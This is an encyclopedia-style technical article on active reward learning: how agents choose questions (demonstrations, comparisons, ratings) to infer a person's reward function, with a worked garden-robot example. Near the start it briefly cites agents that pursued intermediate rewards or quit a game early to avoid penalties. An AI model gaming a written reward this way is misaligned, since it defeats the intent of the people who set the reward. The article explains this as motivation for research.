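# Active learning of reward functions from human queries

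## Learning a reward function by asking a person

Active learning of reward functions is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot, a simulated driver or a language model, learns what a person wants by asking. The agent picks a question and treats the answer as evidence about a *reward function*, a rule that assigns a number to each situation the agent can get into, with higher numbers for situations the person prefers. It then works out how to behave to collect as much reward as possible. The word "active" refers to the choice of questions. Answering takes a person's time, so the agent tries to ask the questions whose answers will help most, and a good part of the research concerns how to define "help most".

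The subject grew out of reinforcement learning, in which a designer normally writes the reward function by hand and a program learns by trial and error to score well on it. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used highway driving to show why writing the function is hard. A driver keeps a safe distance, stays away from the kerb and far from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and avoids changing lanes too often. A hand-written reward needs an exact weight for each of these, and although both researchers could drive, they did not believe they could supply the weights. In practice, engineers adjust the weights until the behaviour looks right. Mistakes in the weights matter because a capable learner optimises the reward as written. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann,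 Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists cases in which agents pursued intermediate rewards without reaching the goal, or quit a game early to avoid negative rewards.

According to Kaufmann and colleagues, having a person score every action in place of a reward function rarely works because it takes too much effort, the learner has to wait for each score, and people find it hard to give consistent numbers. The usual remedy is to fit a model of the reward to a modest number of answers and use the model to score everything else. In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) assume that the agent can easily try things out in its environment but that the expert's answers are hard to get, so they aim for good behaviour after as few questions as possible.

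A *query* here is any question to a person whose answer gives evidence about the reward function. The agent can ask what the person would do (a behaviour query), which of several behaviours is better (a comparison query), or how good one behaviour is (a rating query).

### The setting

Most of this work describes the agent's world as a *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the present state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions in each state. Its *return* is the discounted reward that it collects on average:

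$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t)\Big]$$

An optimal policy is one with the highest return. Here the agent knows, or can easily find out by experiment, everything in this list except $R$.

Many methods follow Abbeel and Ng and write the reward as a weighted sum of *features*, measurable properties of a state such as "in the middle lane" or "has just hit another car". The reward is then $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ lists the features and $w$ their weights, so the agent has only a short list of weights to learn. The return becomes $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ is the average discounted total of each feature under policy $\pi$. Once the agent has worked out $\mu(\pi)$, it can compute the policy's return under any candidate weights with one dot product.

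Active reward learning takes many of its methods from the older problem of *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined this problem as recovering a reward function from observed optimal behaviour. The learner does not choose which demonstrations it sees. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observed that such data almost never determine a single reward function. In their small example, an expert keeps returning to one state, from which chance leads to several others, and a high reward at any of three different states explains the behaviour equally well. They therefore assigned a probability to every candidate reward function. A learner that chooses its questions needs something like this distribution, called the *posterior over rewards*, to know what it is still unsure about.

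### From an answer to a belief

The posterior comes from Bayes' rule. The new probability of a candidate reward is proportional to its old probability times the probability that a person with that reward would have given the answer:

$$P(R \mid \text{answer}) \propto P(\text{answer} \mid R)\, P(R)$$

The factor $P(\text{answer} \mid R)$ is the *response model*, an assumption about how people answer.

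A garden robot carries tools from a shed to a house, and it can either cut across a flower bed or go round by the path. The owner's reward function is one of two candidates, *haste* or *flowers*. The path has a reward of 6 under both, while the shortcut has a reward of 10 under *haste* and −2 under *flowers*. The robot initially assigns a probability of 0.7 to *haste* and 0.3 to *flowers*, and it assumes that the owner answers questions correctly 85% of the time. It shows the owner both routes and asks which is better, and the owner picks the path.

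For flowers the product is 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.255, and for haste it is 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.105. Dividing each by their sum, 0.36, gives probabilities of 0.71 for flowers and 0.29 for haste. One fallible answer has made flowers more probable than haste, but haste is still plausible. If the owner answers a second question of the same kind in the same way, the probability of flowers rises to 0.93.

A flat 85% is a simplification. For behaviour queries the standard response model is the *Boltzmann* model, which Ramachandran and Amir used for an expert's actions:

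$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{b} \exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,b))}$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The number $\beta$ measures how reliable the person is. At zero the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the person almost always takes the best action. For comparison queries the standard is the *Bradley-Terry* model, a logistic curve in the difference between the two returns:

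$$P(\xi_1 \text{ preferred to } \xi_2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\beta\,[G(\xi_1) - G(\xi_2)]\big)}$$

where $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ are the two behaviours on show. Mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. If $\beta$ is such that the garden's owner answers correctly 85% of the time when the routes differ by 4 points, the same owner is right 97% of the time when they differ by 8.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats every kind of answer as a choice from a set of options, where the probability of choosing an option grows exponentially with its reward. The two formulas are special cases of this model: the logistic curve applies when the set holds two behaviours, and the model of demonstrations applies when it holds every behaviour the person could have shown. An agent can therefore combine different kinds of answers in one posterior. The paper also argues for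 the exponential form on the grounds that it assumes the least about a person beyond the fact that their choices are, on average, close to the best option.

That argument supports a convenient default, but it is hardly evidence about people. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that human demonstrations are seldom perfectly optimal or Boltzmann-rational, so the learner's model is often wrong in practice. In the garden example, suppose the owner is right only 60% of the time but the robot still assumes 85%. After two answers in favour of the path, the robot should assign flowers a probability of 0.49, but it assigns 0.93.

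### Measuring doubt and measuring error

*Entropy* measures how unsure the agent is. For an unknown quantity $X$ with possible values $x$ it is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x)$$

in bits: zero for certainty, one for an even bet between two possibilities. The *information gain* of a query is the fall in entropy that the agent expects from the answer, averaged over the answers it might get:

$$I(X; Y) = H(X) - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H(X \mid Y = y)\big]$$

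The robot began with 0.88 bits of entropy about the owner's reward. It assigned probability 0.64 to the answer "shortcut", which would have left 0.37 bits, and 0.36 to the answer "path", which would leave 0.87. The expected remaining entropy was therefore 0.55 bits, for an information gain of about 0.33. The owner answered "path", so the robot's uncertainty barely fell, though it now favored the other reward. Information gain is the reduction in entropy expected before the answer, and a single surprising answer can even raise the entropy.

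Entropy takes no account of how much a mistake costs. *Regret* does. The regret of a policy is the return of the best policy minus the return of the policy in use, both under the true reward:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) = \max_{\pi'} G(\pi', R) - G(\pi, R)$$

The agent does not know the true reward, so it must combine the regrets under the candidate reward functions. *Bayesian regret* is their average over the posterior, $\mathbb{E}_{R}[\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R)]$. *Maximum regret* is the largest regret under any reward function that the agent still considers possible, $\max_{R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R)$.

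| Route | Regret if haste | Regret if flowers | Bayesian regret before the answer | Bayesian regret after the answer "path" | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0 | 8 | 2.4 | 5.7 | 8 |
| Path | 4 | 0 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 4 |

Before the question, a robot that minimises Bayesian regret cuts across the flowers, and one that minimises maximum regret goes round them. After the answer, both go round. The maximum regrets in the last column stay the same, because a fallible answer never rules out a candidate reward function. To learn from such answers, an agent that relies on maximum regret must therefore either discard candidates once they become improbable enough or weight each regret by the candidate's probability.

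Ramachandran and Amir proved that Bayesian regret is minimised by the optimal policy for the average reward function under the posterior, because the return of a fixed policy is linear in the reward. There is therefore no need to search over policies and rewards together. In the garden, before the question, the average return was 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.4 for the shortcut and 6 for the path, so the shortcut was the better choice, as in the table.

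### Many rewards, one best policy

Very different reward functions can share the same best policy, so how close a learner's reward function comes to the true one can be a misleading measure of the learner. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. So does *potential shaping*, which assigns an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$. Over a whole run, the added terms cancel except for $-\Phi$ of the starting state, which is the same whatever the agent does. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any demonstration.

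Skalse and colleagues determined exactly how much ambiguity remains when the learner has unlimited data. If the person always acts optimally, the learner cannot distinguish between reward functions that make the same actions optimal. A Boltzmann-rational person reveals more, because the frequency of each mistake indicates how much reward it loses. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contains the same condition for the Boltzmann case: the reward is determined except for potential shaping and any redistribution of reward among the possible next states that keeps its average fixed. Noisy comparisons that follow the logistic curve are likewise more informative than faultless ones, because they convey the distances between options as well as their order. The order alone may not be enough when outcomes depend on chance. For example, knowing that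 someone prefers A to B and B to C does not settle whether they would take B over a coin toss between A and C. The researchers stress that these results depend heavily on the precise form of the noise, and people's mistakes may not take that form.

A learner can have a large reward error and still have a small policy error, so it can ask fewer questions by focusing on policy error. Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that gathers food for a person, has only four moves, and may ask for ratings of a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. Only two routes could be best, and both pick up the cherry while neither reaches the pear. The robot would ask about all four items to learn an accurate reward function, but it can find the best route by asking only about the apple and the corn, though it may still be quite wrong about pears. An earlier method by Abbeel and Ng also tolerates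 reward error, and it asks no questions. It matches the expert's feature totals, which guarantees a return close to the expert's even if the method never recovers the expert's reward function.

There is still a case for caring about the reward function, because the robot's ignorance about pears is harmless only while pears stay out of reach. Skalse and colleagues proved a strong version of this for rewards that depend on the next state. If the learner's data don't determine how reward is divided among the possible next states, the learned reward may take any value wherever the transition probabilities later change. An agent therefore needs to know more about the reward function if it will use it in a new environment than if it will act in only one fixed environment.

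### The query loop

For all their differences, the methods share one loop:

1. Start with a prior over reward functions and a supply of possible queries.
2. Give each possible query a score, using the current posterior.
3. Put the query with the best score to the person.
4. Update the posterior with the answer.
5. Repeat until the budget of questions runs out or further answers would change little, then compute a policy for the learned reward.

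The score in step 2 is the *selection rule*, also called the "acquisition function". It may be the information gain about the reward or about the best policy, or some measure of regret. The supply of queries in step 1 matters too. In small problems, Lindner and colleagues let the agent consider every possible query. In larger ones, they draw queries from behaviour that the agent generates itself, for instance by following policies that might be optimal. Most methods are *greedy*, meaning they choose each query as though it were the last. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that few researchers plan a whole series of questions because doing so is itself a sequential decision problem under uncertainty, with a combinatorial number of possible moves.

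The alternative to the loop is to choose the examples beforehand, usually at random, have a person label them all, and then fit a reward function. Lopes and Montesano (2014), in *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, distinguish an active learner, which decides what data to gather, from a passive one, which takes what arrives. A simple example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the most extra time the garden's owner would accept to spare the flowers is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60 minutes, and the owner always answers correctly. The robot can ask, "If the path takes this much longer, which way should I go?" If it always asks about the middle of the remaining range, each answer halves the range, and five answers narrow it to under two minutes. Five questions about random durations leave a range of about seventeen minutes on average, because about two of them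 typically fall outside the remaining range and the others seldom split it in the middle.

Real problems have many weights to learn, people make mistakes, and often no available question splits the possibilities evenly. Lopes and Montesano listed limited theoretical understanding among the weaknesses of active learning. Researchers therefore need to measure its advantage over random choice in each case. Kaufmann and colleagues include some methods that pick queries at random in their table of published methods.

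## Asking what the person would do

The simplest behaviour query describes a situation and asks the person which action they would take. *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lopes, Melo and Montesano, 2009) gave the first method for choosing such queries. Its agent begins with a few demonstrated actions and can then ask about any state. It treats each answer as a noisy choice under the Boltzmann model and updates its posterior over rewards.

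To choose which state to ask about, Lopes and colleagues measured the agent's uncertainty about the policy rather than the reward. Even the greatest uncertainty about a state's reward may not affect what the agent should do, as with the food-gathering robot's ignorance about pears.

### Finding the state where the policies disagree

The agent chooses a query in six steps:

1. Draw a sample of reward functions from the posterior.
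2. Solve the decision process for each sampled reward, which gives one policy per reward.
3. For every state and action, collect the probabilities that these policies give to the action.
4. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins and count the share of the probabilities in each bin.
5. Compute the entropy of those shares and average it over the actions in the state.
6. Ask about the state with the highest average, add the answer to the data and start again.

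In symbols, the score of a state is

$$\bar H(s) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a}\sum_{k}\mu_{sa}(k)\,\log_2 \mu_{sa}(k)$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $\mu_{sa}(k)$ is the share of sampled rewards whose policy gives action $a$ a probability in bin $k$. The bins are there because entropy behaves badly for continuous quantities, where it can even be negative.

Suppose the garden robot has sampled four equally probable reward functions and can take two actions, A and B, at each of four places. The owner is as reliable as before, choosing correctly 85% of the time when 4 points are at stake. The table uses ten bins. Its last column shows how much information one answer gives about the reward, a measure Lopes and colleagues did not use.

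| Place | Advantage of A over B under the four rewards | Probability of A | Mean entropy | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower bed | +8, +8, −8, −8 | 0.97, 0.97, 0.03, 0.03 | 1 bit | 0.80 bits |
| Fork in the path | +1, +1, −1, −1 | 0.61, 0.61, 0.39, 0.39 | 1 bit | 0.03 bits |
| Gate | +1, +1, +4, +4 | 0.61, 0.61, 0.85, 0.85 | 1 bit | 0.06 bits |
| Lawn | +8, +8, +10, +10 | 0.97, 0.97, 0.99, 0.99 | 0 bits | under 0.01 bits |

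The mean entropy measures how much the sampled policies disagree about the probabilities of the actions. It correctly steers the robot away from asking about the lawn, where the rewards differ but lead to almost the same behaviour. However, it gives the flower bed and the fork the same score, although a mistake loses 8 points at the flower bed and 1 point at the fork. The gate scores just as high, even though A is the better action there under all four rewards. The score also doesn't reflect how much a single answer would reveal. At the fork, the owner chooses almost at random, so one answer would barely reduce the robot's uncertainty.

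*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) objects that the method may lead the agent to ask about a state where it already knows the best action, as the gate illustrates. The paper's own example works less well. In it, the person takes the best action with a probability of either about 0.9997 or about 0.99999, which the paper counts as two distinct values with an entropy of one bit. Unless the bins are narrower than about 1/3000, both values fall into the top bin, the entropy is zero, and the agent correctly asks about the other state. The objection holds when the probabilities are far enough apart, as they are at the gate. *Risk-aware active inverse reinforcement learning*, a later method, avoids the problem by scoring each state by how much the agent could lose there.

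### When choosing the state pays off

Lopes and colleagues first tried the method on a line of 21 states running from −1 to 1, where the agent can step left or right. The reward was highest at 0.15, and the agent started with only the assumption that the reward was quadratic. From six demonstrated actions, three at each end, it could infer that the peak lay between −0.8 and 0.8. In the run they report, it then asked about 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, and after those four answers it had the correct policy. This is close to bisection, the repeated halving that the garden robot used for its questions about extra time. The pattern arises without being programmed, because the policies differ most near the middle of the interval where the peak may lie, so the entropy is highest there.

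On a 15 by 15 grid, the agent had to find one rewarded cell. With active queries, it needed about a third as many answers as with random ones to reach the same policy error, averaged over 50 trials. On a 10 by 10 grid where each cell had its own independent reward, active queries had no apparent advantage. The researchers judged that any small benefit was not worth the extra computation.

The difference is how much one answer reveals about other states. With a single goal cell, the answer "north" makes every goal to the south less likely, which changes the agent's predictions across the whole grid. With 100 unrelated rewards, an answer in one corner gives the agent little information about the opposite corner. Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that if the agent allows every possible reward function, then every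 possible policy is optimal for at least one of them. A 100-state grid with four actions has $4^{100}$ such policies, about $10^{60}$, and knowing the best action in 99 states does not logically determine the best action in the hundredth. The agent must then ask about every state, and the order hardly matters.

A structured prior links the rewards of different states. The designer can write the reward in terms of a few features, or give more probability to reward functions in which neighbouring cells have similar values. The saving from active queries therefore depends partly on what the designer built into the prior, and if that is wrong, the agent will generalise wrongly from few answers.

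The amount of computation required also limited the method. To sample from the posterior, the agent takes a random walk through the space of reward functions and solves a decision process at each step. On a grid of 100 states, this took around 12,000 samples. Lopes and colleagues therefore devised a faster version, which climbs to the most probable reward function in around 50 steps and then draws 20 samples near it, solving about 70 decision processes in total. They used this version in both grid tests. It explores only one peak of the posterior, so it can miss the right answer when there are several. The null result on the 10 by 10 grid therefore comes from an approximate posterior with 40 local samples for 100 unknown rewards, and is weaker evidence than the argument about structure.

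### Generalised binary search

Melo and Lopes replaced the entropy with a simpler score and proved how many questions it needs. The agent holds a finite list of candidate reward functions, each with a probability. In every state it adds up the probability of the candidates that favour each action, and takes the largest total, $p_{\max}(s)$. When each candidate has one best action per state, the score is

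$$W(s) = 2\,p_{\max}(s) - 1$$

and the agent asks about the state with the lowest score. In the garden table, $W$ is 0 at the flower bed and the fork, where the candidates split evenly, and 1 at the gate and on the lawn. The robot no longer asks about the gate, because only the identity of the best action counts. It is still indifferent between the flower bed and the fork.

The full algorithm adds a special case for when two groups of states have different predicted actions but only one candidate distinguishes between them. This can only happen if that candidate holds a decisive share of the probability, and the agent tests it by asking about one of the two groups.

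The proof needs several assumptions. The true reward must be on the list, and each candidate must have exactly one best action in each state. The agent must assume that the person errs more often than they really do. Finally, a chain of neighbouring groups must connect all the states, where two groups are neighbours if just one candidate prescribes different actions in them. Under these conditions the agent identifies the right candidate with probability above $1-\delta$ after

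$$t \ge \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ln\frac{|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

answers, where $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of distinct candidates. The rate $\lambda$ grows as the person becomes more reliable and as the available questions split the candidates more evenly.

With two actions, a person who errs 10% of the time, an agent that assumes a 20% error rate, and questions that split the candidates well, $\lambda$ is about 0.094, and 99 answers are enough to find the right one of 500 candidates with 95% probability. Doubling the list to 1,000 adds only about seven answers. This logarithmic growth makes binary search attractive, but it depends on the chain of neighbours. A list of every possible policy breaks the chain and brings back the problem of unstructured rewards.

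In the experiments, the agent did better than such a bound would suggest. It chose among 500 candidates, one of them correct, and needed around 10 answers to identify it in a simulated driving task with 16,875 states and around 20 in a maze with 900 states. The maze was harder, possibly because its only reward was at the exit, so many candidates agreed over large areas. However, these results provide little evidence about the theorem, because Melo and Lopes gave the agent the person's exact error rate, which makes $\lambda$ zero in their formula and the bound empty. Several of the tasks also had more than one best action per state. They compared the method with other active rules and found mostly small differences, but this part of the study has no random baseline, so it does not show how many answers the active choice saved.

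### Choosing where a demonstration starts

Single-state questions suit a board game better than a car. A driver makes many small decisions every second, and would probably find it easier to drive a simulator for a minute than to label a hundred unconnected snapshots. With this in mind, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent choose only the starting state, and the person supplies the whole demonstration from there. The agent picks the start $s_0$ with the highest expected information gain about the reward:

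$$\mathrm{EIG}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{R}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \mid R, s_0}\big[\log p(\tau \mid R, s_0) - \log p(\tau \mid s_0)\big]$$

To estimate how informative a demonstration would be, the agent samples reward functions from its posterior and uses the Boltzmann model to simulate a few demonstrations $\tau$ for each. It then compares each demonstration's probability under the reward that produced it with its average probability over the sampled rewards. A large difference means seeing the demonstration would help tell the rewards apart. The environment's transition probabilities cancel out, so the comparison depends only on the probabilities of the person's choices.

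One of their test worlds was a 6 by 6 grid with a goal, ordinary path, and patches of mud, water and lava whose penalties the agent had to learn. One corner was a "jail" that nobody could leave. The jail exposed a flaw in an earlier rule for whole demonstrations, proposed by Kweon, Hwang and Park in 2023. Under that rule, the agent requests demonstrations starting where it is least able to predict the person's actions. All actions have the same effect in the jail, so a Boltzmann person picks at random and the agent can never predict the choice. The agent therefore asked for demonstrations from the jail every time and learned nothing useful.

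The jail shows the difference between unpredictability that comes from the agent's ignorance, which shrinks as the person answers queries, and unpredictability that comes from the person's indifference or error, which does not. Information gain measures only the first. Bajgar and colleagues make a similar criticism of Lopes's method, but it does not apply to the jail. Every sampled policy gives the same probability to each action there, so the policies agree and the entropy across them is zero.

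In this world, choosing starts by information gain beat random starts and the other rules, both in the remaining uncertainty about the reward and in the return of the learned policy. It also did better on a 7 by 7 grid where each cell had its own random reward, the kind of problem on which Lopes and colleagues had found no advantage from active queries. The two studies differ in their queries, their selection rules and the quality of their posterior samples. Also, even a prior over unrelated rewards makes some policies far more probable than others, because a cell with a high reward attracts paths from all around it. An answer near that cell is therefore evidence about the whole neighbourhood. The lack of structure in the rewards explains why active queries may help little, but it does not guarantee that they will.

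In these tests, a whole demonstration taught the agent more than a single answer, but a batch of single-state answers as long as an average demonstration, about eight or nine actions, taught it more than the demonstration did. The agent can choose every state in such a batch, whereas a demonstration covers only the states the person happens to reach. On the grid with mud and lava, even one well-chosen answer was nearly as good as a demonstration, since almost all the information lay in a few states. The better query thus depends on whether eight isolated answers take the person more time and effort than one continuous run. The experiments cannot show which takes more, because simulated experts gave all the answers.

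### Guarantees for the learned policy

An agent may need different questions to learn the reward than to learn to act well. In their follow-up on *PAC apprenticeship learning*, Bajgar and colleagues designed a rule for choosing questions that help the agent act well. "PAC" stands for *probably approximately correct*, which here means that the agent's policy should have regret below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ under the agent's own posterior.

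The rule starts from the *immediate regret* of a policy $\pi$ in a state, which is the return lost by taking its action there once and acting optimally afterwards:

$$V^*(s) - Q^*(s,\pi(s))$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the best return available from $s$. If this loss stays below $\epsilon(1-\gamma)$ in every state, the discounted losses add up to less than $\epsilon$. For each state and each alternative action, the agent asks itself whether the policy's choice is at least as good, worse by less than the threshold, or worse by more. It then makes the query that is expected to give the most information about this set of verdicts.

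The guarantee rests on a counting argument. As long as no policy meets the standard, there is some state where the current choice has a real chance of being badly wrong and also a real chance of being best. A Boltzmann person acts differently in the two cases, so an answer there carries at least a certain minimum of information:

$$\frac{\delta\,\big(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\big)^2}{4|\mathcal{A}|^2(|\mathcal{A}|-1)^3|\mathcal{S}|}$$

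where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. The agent began with a finite amount of uncertainty, so dividing that amount by the minimum gives a limit on the expected number of queries. According to Bajgar and colleagues, this is the first such guarantee for active inverse reinforcement learning with a fallible expert.

The limit is useless for predicting how many queries the agent will need. For 100 states, four actions, $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ of 0.1, a $\beta$ of 4 and a discount factor of 0.9, it comes to more than a trillion. In practice, on a 10 by 10 grid with random rewards and two possible starting states, the agent had a policy with no regret after about 50 single-state answers, and its posterior met the PAC standard with both tolerances at 0.1.

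That result came from a variant that weights each state by how often the policy visits it. The unweighted rule, which the theorems cover, did about as well as choosing queries by how much they reveal about the reward. The weighting helped because, with only two starting states, much of the grid doesn't affect the agent's return. On an 8 by 8 grid where the agent could start anywhere, rules aimed at the reward and rules aimed at regret performed about equally well on both measures, and the older risk-aware method roughly matched them.

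All of this assumes that the agent will act in the environment where it learned. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with agents that must later act under different dynamics, where their actions have different effects. The learner chooses the dynamics under which the expert gives each demonstration. It first cycles through the available dynamics until its estimate is reliable, then picks those with the highest information gain. The error on the available dynamics shrinks roughly as $1/n$ after $n$ demonstrations, regardless of how many dynamics there are. In the experiments, the method matched the baselines' transfer performance while using up to five times fewer demonstrations.

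### When people can judge but not perform

A demonstration can be very informative because the choice of an action depends on everything that follows from it. A single step towards a distant goal is therefore evidence about rewards many states away. Melo and Lopes compared actions with direct statements of the reward in a simulated grid and concluded that the learner generally gets more information from actions, except when the reward function is unusually informative. If only the goal has a reward, for example, being told that one more empty cell is worth zero barely helps. The learner can also end up performing better than its teacher, because a person who follows the Boltzmann model sometimes takes a poor action by chance, and an agent that has worked out the reward can avoid those mistakes.

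These advantages depend on the person being able to do the task. Melo and Lopes give the example of someone who wants an agent to learn its way through a complicated maze but gets lost in it themselves. That person can still reward the agent for reaching the exit. Similarly, someone using a robot arm may know exactly where the cup should go but be clumsy at steering the arm there.

Clumsiness misleads the robot more than random noise does when it always causes the same error. Suppose the garden's owner steers the robot by remote control and cannot manage the tight bend in the path, so the robot ends up in the flowers. If the robot assumes that the owner shows the preferred route 85% of the time, it raises its probability for *haste* from the original 0.7 to 0.93, and further demonstrations with the same fault raise it more. The response model assumes that the owner chose this route, but the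 owner was unable to steer the other one. Asking "Which way should I go here?" would avoid the problem, because the owner can name the path without steering.

Active selection may make this worse, because an agent that selects questions for their informativeness will tend to ask about rare or difficult situations, where people have the least practice. The simulated experts above perform worse in unfamiliar states only to the extent that the options there are close in value. Lopes and Montesano note that classical active learning assumed an unbiased and consistent source of answers, and that human answers are often neither.

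There is little direct evidence on people. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) describes a study in which 15 participants controlled a robot arm from a keyboard. It compared learning from five demonstrations with a method that combines demonstrations and comparisons. The number of answers was set so that both methods did about equally well with a simulated person, so the study is a fairly direct test of what changes when real people answer. The paper suggests that learning from preferences may cope better with badly chosen features and a lack of variety in training. With so few participants and a keyboard as the controller, the study cannot show how people would do with an easier interface.

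*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) likewise reports that, in simulations, a robot arm learned more from demonstrations and preferences together than from the initial demonstrations alone. In one set-up, each of 500 simulated people gave one demonstration and then ten preferences. Some of the benefit of combining the two must come from having more answers.

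A designer can measure how well people demonstrate before relying on their demonstrations. In the user study of *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), participants saw the reward function as a list of what each coloured tile was worth, then gave both demonstrations and comparisons for it. Because the true reward is known, the designer can estimate how reliable each person is at each kind of question and fit a separate $\beta$ for each. If a person's demonstrations are poor and their comparisons are good, the agent should give the demonstrations less weight or stop asking for them.

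The two kinds of answer can also work in sequence. In experiments with Atari games in 2018, demonstrations gave the agent a starting point and comparisons refined the result. A rough demonstration can show the agent which of many possible behaviours are worth exploring, and the person can then judge attempts they could not have performed themselves.

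## Asking the person to rate or compare behaviour

In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) taught a robot hand to pick up a box using a person's ratings rather than demonstrations. The robot tried many grasps, and a person occasionally rated one from −1000 to 1000. A model fitted to these few ratings supplied the reward for every other attempt.

Engineers have devised many formulas for the stability of a grasp, but robots have learned better grasps from people who moved the robot's hand into position. Daniel and colleagues wanted to use the same human knowledge without requiring anyone to operate the robot.

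### A model of the ratings

The robot reduces each attempt to a few measured *outcomes*, such as the force on each fingertip, and the method assumes that the person's rating depends only on these. Learning then runs in rounds:

1. The robot makes a batch of attempts with its current policy.
2. The reward model predicts a rating for each attempt.
3. A selection rule picks the attempt most worth asking about. If a rating seems worthwhile, the robot repeats the attempt in front of the person, who rates it.
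4. The robot updates the model and looks for another attempt to ask about.
5. When no attempt is worth a question, the robot shifts its policy towards the attempts with high predicted ratings and starts the next round.

The reward model is a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions. For any outcome it gives a predicted rating and a margin of error. It assumes that similar outcomes have similar ratings, so the margin is narrow near outcomes the person has rated and wide far away from them. The similarity of two outcomes $o$ and $o'$ is

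$$k(o,o') = \theta_0^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert o-o'\rVert^2}{2\theta_1^2}\right)$$

where $\theta_0$ is the typical size of a rating and $\theta_1$ is the distance over which ratings stay similar. The prediction and its variance are

$$\mu(o) = k^{\top}K^{-1}r, \qquad \sigma^2(o) = k(o,o) - k^{\top}K^{-1}k$$

Here $r$ lists the ratings so far, $k$ holds the similarities between $o$ and the rated outcomes, and $K$ holds the similarities among the rated outcomes, with the variance $\beta$ of the person's errors added along its diagonal. (This $\beta$ measures noise, unlike the $\beta$ of the Boltzmann model, which measures reliability.)

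Suppose the model initially predicts a rating of 0 for every grasp, give or take 10 points. The person's errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, and ratings stay similar over about 1 newton of grip force. The person rates one grasp at 8. For another grasp with the same force, the model now predicts 7.7, give or take 2.0. For a grasp 1 newton away, it predicts 4.7, give or take 8.0. At 3 newtons away, the prediction is almost back to 0, give or take 10.

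In the 2014 version, the selection rules came from *Bayesian optimisation*, a set of methods for finding the maximum of an unknown function with few measurements. The rule that needed the fewest ratings was *probability of improvement*, which favours the outcome most likely to beat the best one rated so far. The robot could ask only about outcomes it had already produced, because it did not know which movements would produce others. It also asked only when $\sigma(o)/\sqrt{\beta}$ exceeded a threshold, because a rating is of little use when the model's uncertainty is no larger than the person's own error. In a simulated reaching task, raising this threshold from 1.3 to 1.5 halved the number of questions and moderately reduced performance.

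In the grasping test, the robot controlled 15 finger joints, had no camera and made 150 attempts per trial. It learned a good grasp in all three trials, after 6, 12 and 27 ratings. A thumb joint broke during the third trial, so the robot had to find another way to hold the box, and it requested more ratings because the new grasps produced unfamiliar forces. With a simple hand-written reward for total grip force, the robot also learned to lift the box, but it tilted the box. The robot then learned to pick up a wooden pestle using only the ratings from the first trial. This worked because the reward was based on fingertip forces, which can be the same for different shapes.

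Ratings also compared well with demonstrations in a simulated task in which an arm had to pass through two points. Five imperfect demonstrations led to a reward of 994, compared with 970 for five ratings. With ten of each, ratings were slightly ahead, at 998 to 996.

### Asking only if the answer would change the policy

Probability of improvement takes no account of the policy, so a robot that uses it may go on asking after its behaviour has stopped improving. Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues (2015), in *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, replaced it with *expected policy divergence*. For each attempt, the robot imagines a rating, adds it to the model and works out its next policy, $\pi^*$. It compares this with $\tilde\pi$, the next policy it would adopt without the rating:

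$$\mathrm{EPD}(o) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim p(r \mid o)}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

KL is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The robot asks the person to rate the attempt with the highest score if that score exceeds a threshold set by the designer. Averaging over every possible rating would take too long, so the robot uses only two, one above its prediction and one below.

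To see how the rule behaves, suppose the garden robot now has three routes. Its model predicts the same rating for each, and rating one route gives no information about the others. To update its policy, the robot multiplies each route's probability by the exponential of that route's predicted rating, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

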